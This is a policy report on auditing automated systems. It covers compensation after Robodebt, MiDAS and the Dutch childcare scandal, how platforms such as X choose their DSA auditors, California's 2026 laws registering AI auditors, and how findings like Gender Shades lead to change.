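Refunding the money was fairly straightforward because the agency's records showed who had paid and how much, so people didn't have to prove a loss. When the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. Divided equally among those who had paid, the compensation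 would have been less than A$300 each.

Murphy had seen too little evidence to conclude that officials knew the scheme was unlawful. The royal commission then obtained and published internal documents, which the claimants' lawyers used to challenge the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed, subject to the court's approval, to pay another A$475 million in compensation for the same debts, more than four times the first amount. Auditors who assess whether a settlement is adequate should therefore ask what evidence the victims had when they accepted it.

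### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared claimants' records with employers' and used fixed rules to identify supposed fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter of a year. It sent people questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer checked, and treated not replying within ten days as evidence of fraud.

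The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $10,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds.

In 2017 the agency published the results of a review of 62,784 fraud findings:

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

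The earlier and better-known error rate of 93% comes from a first batch of 22,427 automated findings. The rate was 44% when staff were involved, which is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference.

Michigan's unemployment agency refunded about $21 million but didn't compensate people for bankruptcies, lost homes or damaged credit records. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state settled for $20 million later that year, nine years after the agency started using MiDAS, its automated fraud-detection system. Only about 3,000 people were eligible, partly because the short deadline for claims against the state had passed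 for people whose money it took earlier.

### Five measures of a compensation scheme

These cases suggest five things an auditor can measure in any large compensation scheme.

| Measure | What to calculate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The remedy rate (people paid / people harmed) | The organisation counts only those who applied |
| Time to payment | Median and longest wait, from the harm and from the application | The clock starts when staff open the file |
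| Adequacy | Amount paid / the person's actual loss | An average conceals the people with the largest losses |
| Burden of proof | Share of claims that fail for lack of documents | People who expect to fail never apply |
| Administrative cost | Running costs / people paid | The total includes help that benefits victims |

How many of the harmed people received compensation was easiest to measure in Australia, where the agency could list everyone who had paid a debt calculated by averaging income. It is hardest to measure in the Netherlands, where recognition as a victim depends partly on a conversation about events that may be 15 years old.

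Administrative cost needs particular care. Dividing the €6.9 billion spent in the Netherlands by 43,753 victims gives about €158,000 each. Only about €1.7 billion of that went on the flat payments and the full assessments, but it would be wrong to call the rest overhead, since it includes additional damages, debt relief and practical help. Staff numbers give a better idea. Tweede Kamer lists the agency's full-time staff every January, from 420 in 2021 to a peak of 2,320 in 2025 and 1,562 in 2026. Assuming steady changes between those dates, the agency used roughly 8,000 staff-years over the five years:

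8,000 / 43,753 ≈ 0.18 years, or a little over two months of full-time work per victim

This includes the work on applications it rejected, but not the work of SGH, municipalities, courts or lawyers.

It is even harder to judge whether compensation was adequate, because the Dutch agency calculates a parent's actual losses only if the parent claims them. Parents who reached an agreement through SGH received over €76,000 more on average, but parents with large losses are more likely to go to SGH, so the average can't be applied to everyone else. The agency also can't tell whether debts used up a parent's compensation. When members of parliament asked how many people had received enough help to get on with their lives, the government replied that it had no number.

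When surveyed about their satisfaction, parents gave the full assessment an average of 7.1 out of 10, and 12% gave it a failing mark. Among parents who had objected to a decision, 41% gave the procedure a failing mark, and 47% thought the outcome did justice to their situation. Satisfaction is worth measuring, but it is not a measure of whether decisions were correct, since a parent who received €30,000 by mistake would probably be satisfied too.

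Some harm can't be measured. The Robodebt commission heard about people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and could not establish how many others there were.

### Flat payments or individual assessment

A flat payment is quick because the official only has to establish that the person was a victim. Victims don't have to prove to the organisation that harmed them how much they lost, which matters most for people who were evicted and no longer have their papers. If 60% of Dutch victims received exactly €30,000 after a full assessment, most victims waited for a calculation that didn't change the amount, although some may have valued the explanation.

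The main drawback of a flat payment is that it gives some people too much and others too little. In the Netherlands, a payment of €30,000 to someone who had to return €800 is hard to defend when another family lost its house. A generous flat payment can also attract so many applicants that it delays help for those with the greatest losses. The Dutch government initially expected a few thousand victims and has received almost 70,000 applications.

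An individual assessment can compensate a family for its actual losses, and a court can check the reasoning. But a committee that used to calculate Dutch parents' losses this way would have needed another 10 to 20 years to finish, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance. A parent who became ill in 2012 may no longer be able to show what caused the illness. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into Australia's Robodebt scheme, doubted that a general compensation scheme was practicable because Robodebt's effects on people had varied so much. She suggested that the money would be better spent on raising benefits.

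The Dutch government now pays additional damages to parents harmed by the childcare benefits scandal as a fixed amount for each kind of event. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, parents have to show that an event plausibly happened, but they don't need formal proof. Officials normally assume that the scandal caused the event. They don't automatically assume this if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for only one or two years, or if the authority corrected its mistake quickly. Even in those cases, they do assume it if the parent had an income at or below subsistence level, lost the benefit while still using childcare, or waited at least 12 months to get it back.

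Parents whose losses don't fit the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation, but then they have to show that the scandal caused the loss and how large it was. They also give up the fixed offer and may end up with less. Suppose a mother has a fixed offer of €50,000 and really lost €90,000. If she can prove everything, she gets €90,000, and if she can't, she gets €20,000. On average, she gains from refusing the offer only if her chance of success, p, satisfies

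90,000p + 20,000(1 − p) > 50,000

p > 43%

Few people who have already lost their savings would gamble at 43%, and the longer wait makes the gamble even less attractive. The government defends the rule on the grounds that a precise calculation should replace a rough estimate, not add to it. Letting parents keep the fixed offer as a minimum would also lead more people to choose the slow route. But the rule deters parents with valid claims and incomplete records as well as parents with weak claims.

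The best order is probably to refund whatever the agency's records show it took, without requiring an application, then pay a modest flat sum, and individually assess only people with large losses. The €30,000 payment was too large for a first step, so mistakes in recognising victims were expensive. At the individual stage, an auditor should compare each final award with the fixed offer the parent gave up, and interview some of the parents who accepted the fixed offer. If many of them had larger losses but no documents, they accepted because they couldn't risk giving up the fixed offer, and a high acceptance rate would not show that the offers were fair.

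## Who chooses, pays and licenses auditors, and who acts on findings

An auditor may discover that a compensation scheme underpays people, or that a platform ignores many of the complaints it receives. Such a finding helps the people affected only if the auditor is willing to report it and somebody has to act on it. In most AI audits, the audited organisation chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different firm next time. X changed its auditor after a critical first audit under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

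### What a harsh opinion costs the auditor

The DSA sets some limits to keep platforms' auditors independent. The fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can't sell related services, such as advice on complying with the Act, to the platform in the year before or after the audit. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

An auditor can obey all these rules and still hope that the client will hire it again. Suppose a firm makes €200,000 profit a year from auditing a platform, and could do up to nine more audits after the first. If it writes mild reports, it has a 95% chance each year of keeping the work. If it writes harsh ones, the chance is 60%. The expected number of further audits is

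mild reports: 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹ ≈ 7.0

harsh reports: 0.60 + 0.60² + … + 0.60⁹ ≈ 1.5

The firm would lose about 5.5 audits, worth €1.1 million, if it were harsh, even though none of its fees depended on a result. The figures are invented, but the incentive to be lenient exists whenever the client chooses its next auditor.

But a company also has a reason to hire strict accountants, because investors may distrust it if its accountants are known to be lenient. This incentive is weaker for platform audits, because a user whose account was wrongly closed can't choose the auditor and may never read the report.

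The client can also influence the criteria, as Google did by choosing the benchmarks for EY's audit of YouTube. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, describes the same approach at Facebook, where EY cited Meta's own definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" decision on a complaint. Holznagel found no case where EY explained why a Meta definition was inadequate.

### X changes its auditor

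FTI Consulting audited X for the year to 23 August 2024 and completed its report four days later. The audit covered, among other duties, X's duty to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, including to public health, civic debate and fundamental rights. The European Commission had been investigating X over this duty since December 2023.

FTI judged X's compliance anyway. According to DSA Observatory, FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give any platform a negative opinion on managing these risks. It found that X hadn't properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to the risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately, but didn't provide the assessment. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating the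 policy purely as a safeguard, and wanted it to consider the risks of leaving the posts up as well.

A platform that gets anything less than a positive report has a month to adopt an audit implementation report. For each recommendation, it must say what it has done or will do, or justify its refusal and describe any alternative. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) includes some improvements. For example, FTI had noticed that the summary of X's terms told users they had "remedies and redress mechanisms" without explaining what these were. X agreed to add a sentence about its complaint process and outside dispute settlement from that November.

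X only partly completed another repair. FTI had asked it to put a link for reports under the DSA on its form pages in the languages of all EU countries. X listed seven of the 24 languages and wrote that compliance was "immediately observable".

X rejected FTI's recommendation to enforce its rules consistently for all accounts, including verified ones and those with many followers, and wrote "Not applicable" under "alternative measures". It replied that context matters, and that posts from large accounts need priority because they can spread further. This is a good reason for moderators to look at large accounts first, but it doesn't address FTI's concern that some accounts enjoyed privileges.

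X also refused to carry out the recommendations on risks to society. DSA Observatory reports that X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO for the next audit.

BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition whose other members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group advises auditors that they should often give no conclusion on a duty the Commission is investigating. BDO followed this advice, so the public never learned from an auditor whether X had corrected the faults in its risk assessments.

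The sequence doesn't prove that X changed auditors to escape criticism. FTI had written its own definition of reasonable assurance, and a company could legitimately prefer an auditor that used a more established standard. But it was predictable that BDO would say nothing about the disputed duties, and of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The DSA allowed the change whatever X's motive.

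### Why auditors withhold opinions

In its first audit of Facebook, EY explained the practice by saying it couldn't be sure it had enough evidence for an opinion, because the Commission's investigation might present "potentially significant contrary evidence". DSA Observatory suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

EY withheld its opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties. Six of them concern reports of illegal content, reasons for restrictions, and complaints, the parts of the Act most useful to someone seeking a remedy.

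Holznagel argues that the law doesn't allow these gaps. Article 37 of the DSA requires the auditor to assess compliance and makes no exception for duties under investigation. A platform can remove sensitive information from the published report, but that doesn't allow the auditor to skip the assessment. EY also couldn't blame a lack of access, since it wrote that Facebook had "cooperated fully". Companies have only limited protection against having to incriminate themselves in an audit, and the auditors hadn't raised this objection.

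The auditors' caution has some basis, because an opinion with reasonable assurance requires sufficient evidence and the Commission may hold documents or complaints that an auditor hasn't seen. But others nearly always hold some evidence that an auditor lacks, and if that were enough to prevent an opinion, auditors could hardly ever give one. An investigation is also a reason to test compliance with a duty more thoroughly.

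X used the Commission's investigation as an excuse to reject FTI's recommendations, and BDO then used it as an excuse not to judge whether X complied. By December 2025, two years after opening the investigation, the Commission still hadn't decided that part of the case. Appeals could add several more years, during which nobody outside the Commission would be checking X's compliance.

### California's register of auditors

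California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which lets the state designate some auditors as especially expert. The next day he signed Adam's Law, which requires audits of companion chatbots.

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits". The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation has for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a chatbot operator has the procedure that Adam's Law requires for suicidal users would count, but a test of how well a model translates Spanish would not.

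California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An auditor pays an annual fee and supplies a description of its services, its certifications, the laws it audits against and the standards it uses. The law requires no examination or minimum qualification to register, although the people assigned to an audit must together have the necessary skills. The register is therefore more like a directory than a professional licence, and the agency must state on it that the state doesn't endorse the auditors listed.

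Registered auditors have to follow rules on conflicts of interest:

- They can't audit an organisation if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- They can't audit a system or control that they helped to design, build or run.
- People working on an audit can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited organisation while the audit lasts.
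- An auditor can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited organisation with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier draft of the bill that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited organisation for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to be lenient.

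Licensed accountants don't have to follow these rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Other auditors can lose their registration after a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and the agency can refer them to the Attorney General. The law specifies no penalty for auditing without registering.

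AB 1405's whistleblower protection covers employees of auditing firms. A firm can't prevent them from telling the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency that the firm is breaking this law, and it can't punish them for doing so. The law doesn't protect an employee of the audited company who shows the auditor a hidden folder of complaints, though other laws may.

Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited organisation. The report must describe the scope, the results, suitable corrections for any deficiency, and any important evidence that the auditor couldn't get. The last requirement stops an auditor from presenting a review of a few policies as a full audit. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report, or the organisation to reply or make the corrections.

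Operators with chatbots already on the market must complete their first audit under Adam's Law by 1 January 2029, the day auditor registration becomes compulsory. AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, so they may not bind the firms that carry out these first audits. Now that AB 1405 is law, the version of Adam's Law written to work with it should take effect. That version does not threaten the lead auditor with perjury, as the other version does.

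### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors, called an independent verification organisation. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency gives this designation to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods to assess them. By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or removing an organisation over matters such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

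These organisations can accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. They must reach their conclusions free of the company's control. Every year they report to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on changes to their funding or governance that bear on their independence. They don't have to publish their findings about any company, and companies don't have to hire them. The Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

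According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the 2025 version of the bill would have created a presumption against liability for harm caused by an AI system that a designated private body had certified. A family suing over a chatbot would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the final law, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is a much better rule for harmed people. A court should still ask what the audit examined, because even a thorough audit of a chatbot's cybersecurity has little bearing on what the chatbot told a suicidal teenager.

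Apart from this rule on lawsuits, affected people barely feature in either law. Neither requires auditors to interview them, read their complaints or check whether they received a remedy. AB 1405 lets any person report an auditor's misconduct, but someone who can't see the audit report will seldom know about it. SB 813 requires the agency to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate". Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety, but they need not include people harmed by AI systems.

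### Objections from business

Business groups mainly argued that auditing AI is too new to regulate in this way. Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) says the field lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and adequate resources. The group represents software companies, and its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY. It wanted international bodies such as ISO to write any standards, and preferred that companies carry out impact assessments instead of being audited.

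The campaign group TechEquity Action replied that a new profession needs structure to develop. It cited automated systems for unemployment and health insurance with error rates above 90%, which independent auditors might have caught before people lost benefits or were accused of fraud. The field's immaturity is a fair reason not to require audits of everything at once, but a poor reason to oppose rules on auditors' conduct, since the lack of such rules is part of the complaint. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) similarly concluded from the industry's letters that the main obstacle to independent audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may do them and how. Impact assessments are useful, but companies write their own, so someone still has to check them.

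The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a draft of SB 813 that would have had a seven-member commission set safety standards. It doubted that seven people could understand medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. This was a strong objection, and the final law has no commission. The agency instead works with existing standards and consults working groups.

TechNet, a trade association, warned of conflicting state rules, pointing to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. Supporters could answer that Congress had passed no national law to replace them. Under SB 813, the agency must also follow existing auditing standards where practicable and avoid making companies repeat similar audits. TechNet and other industry groups called AB 1405's whistleblower protection unnecessary because state and federal law already protected employees. Some duplication seems acceptable,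 since an auditor's employee may be the only person who knows that a colleague fabricated a test.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards a system with more required audits. That seems right, but the laws let the audited company choose its auditor, so X could have changed firms under California's rules too.

### Other ways to choose and pay

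Legislators have several ways to weaken the company's influence. They can also combine them.

| Arrangement | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator appoints the auditor | The company can't pick a lenient firm or dismiss a strict one | The regulator may choose badly, or want a result that makes its own work look good |
| Companies pay into a common fund | No auditor depends on one client's money | The industry may press for cheap audits, and somebody must share out the work |
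| Auditors rotate after a fixed term | A new firm may notice what the old one missed | The company may choose the next firm, which must learn the system from scratch |
| An overseer inspects auditors | Auditors risk punishment for careless or dishonest work | The overseer checks only a sample, often years later |
| The law protects uninvited researchers | The company neither chooses nor pays them | They usually can't see internal records |

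The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution.

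The experiment made several changes at once, and in its second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings, so it can't show how much each change contributed. It is also easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions than to judge whether a platform treated a complaint fairly. Even so, the result is strong evidence that auditors respond to how clients hire them, and that companies behave differently when auditors report honestly.

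Some regulators can control an audit that a company pays for, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did with the outside consultants who reviewed payment protection insurance. AI laws have mostly gone no further than licensing auditors. Under the EU's AI Act, providers that need a notified body can usually choose among those a public authority has approved. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. The bill required the developers to hire the auditors, but each audit report had to disclose conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

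At least one company that would have to pay for pooled funding supports it. In a framework published in June 2026 and quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. METR already refuses payment for its risk assessments, but it still depends on the companies for access. Pooled funding would therefore work best if evaluators also had a legal right of access.

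X replaced its auditor after one critical report, at a time of its own choosing. Rotation with fixed terms would stop a platform from doing this on its own if the auditor were also protected from dismissal. Suppose a platform had to appoint a firm for four years, could remove it only with the Commission's consent, and couldn't reappoint it. The firm would expect three more audits after the first whether its report was harsh or mild, so the €1.1 million penalty in the earlier example would disappear. The platform could still choose a firm with a reputation for leniency at the start.

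Financial auditors also have overseers who inspect their work. DSA Observatory notes that in late 2025 the British regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unconnected with X. Professional standards evidently don't guarantee honest work, so someone has to check the auditors' files. Under the DSA, the platform itself must verify its auditor's abilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. California's agency can investigate a registered auditor after a report of misconduct, but AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine inspections.

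### Researchers whom nobody invited

Academics, journalists and campaigners can test a system without being hired to do so, as researchers did when they reported fake nude images to X. They have no client to please, but a company can close their accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. In 2020 an American federal court held that researchers wouldn't commit a crime under the main federal hacking law merely by breaking websites' terms of service to test for discrimination. Companies can still block researchers or sue them for breach of contract.

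The DSA goes further by giving qualifying researchers a right to publicly accessible data on the largest platforms. A broader legal protection could cover anyone who tests a system in good faith, takes only the data they need, protects people's privacy and gives the company time to fix dangerous faults. Companies reasonably worry that criminals would pretend to be researchers, so the protection should depend on what people do with the access.

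AB 1405 may accidentally hinder uninvited researchers. Its ban on conducting a covered audit without registering applies to any "person", and its definition of a covered audit doesn't mention payment or a client. Read literally, the law might require registration from a student who checks whether a company's complaint procedure meets state law, and from the company's own internal auditors. The Legislature probably didn't intend this, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works "on behalf of a third party". The agency can issue regulations and should use them to exclude both groups before 2029.

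### From a finding to a change

Even honest, well-protected auditors depend on others to act on their findings. In *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reviewed audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors hoped for. They argue that whether anyone acts on an audit depends on its design and the institutions around it, as well as the quality of the testing.

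Change usually begins when a finding is published, because regulators, courts, journalists and harmed people can then use it. New York City's hiring law requires little beyond publication, so an employer can publish a poor impact ratio and change nothing. The DSA also requires companies to answer the auditor's recommendations in an implementation report. X's refusals were weak, but they are public, so anyone can compare them with FTI's recommendations. A company that has to explain a refusal in writing may also find that it has no reason to refuse, and make the change.

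A company that must respond to audit findings can still refuse to act on them. Only a body with legal power can impose deadlines and sanctions, and under the DSA that is mainly the Commission. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to public data. European Interest's *Digital Services Act* reports that X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would deal with the checkmarks, and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches. The Commission based the fine on its own investigation, so the case doesn't show that a critical audit leads to a penalty.

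After the deadline, someone has to repeat the test. The best-known example in AI involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the study named the companies.

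Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Product | First audit | Re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The error rate for lighter-skinned men was below 1% in every test. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their systems, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 50% to 90%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did worse in 2018 than any of the three.

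Publicity probably caused much of the improvement, though the comparison can't prove it. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores, so they might have been improving as well. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so a company could have adjusted its software to them without improving as much on other faces. The results are for products sold in 2018 and can't be used to judge face analysis today.

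The first audit made change likely by naming the companies, giving each a number that customers could compare with its competitors', and using a test that others could repeat. Audits of complaint handling can do the same. For example, an auditor could publish that a platform wrongly rejected 30% of sampled appeals, give the figures for similar platforms, and repeat the audit a year later with new appeals.

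The re-audit of face analysis covered only the products and did not include a search for people whom earlier versions had misclassified. An auditor who returns after a year to review how a platform handles complaints should also check the appeals that the first audit found the platform had wrongly rejected. The platform might have cut its error rate from 30% to 5% without reopening any of those accounts.
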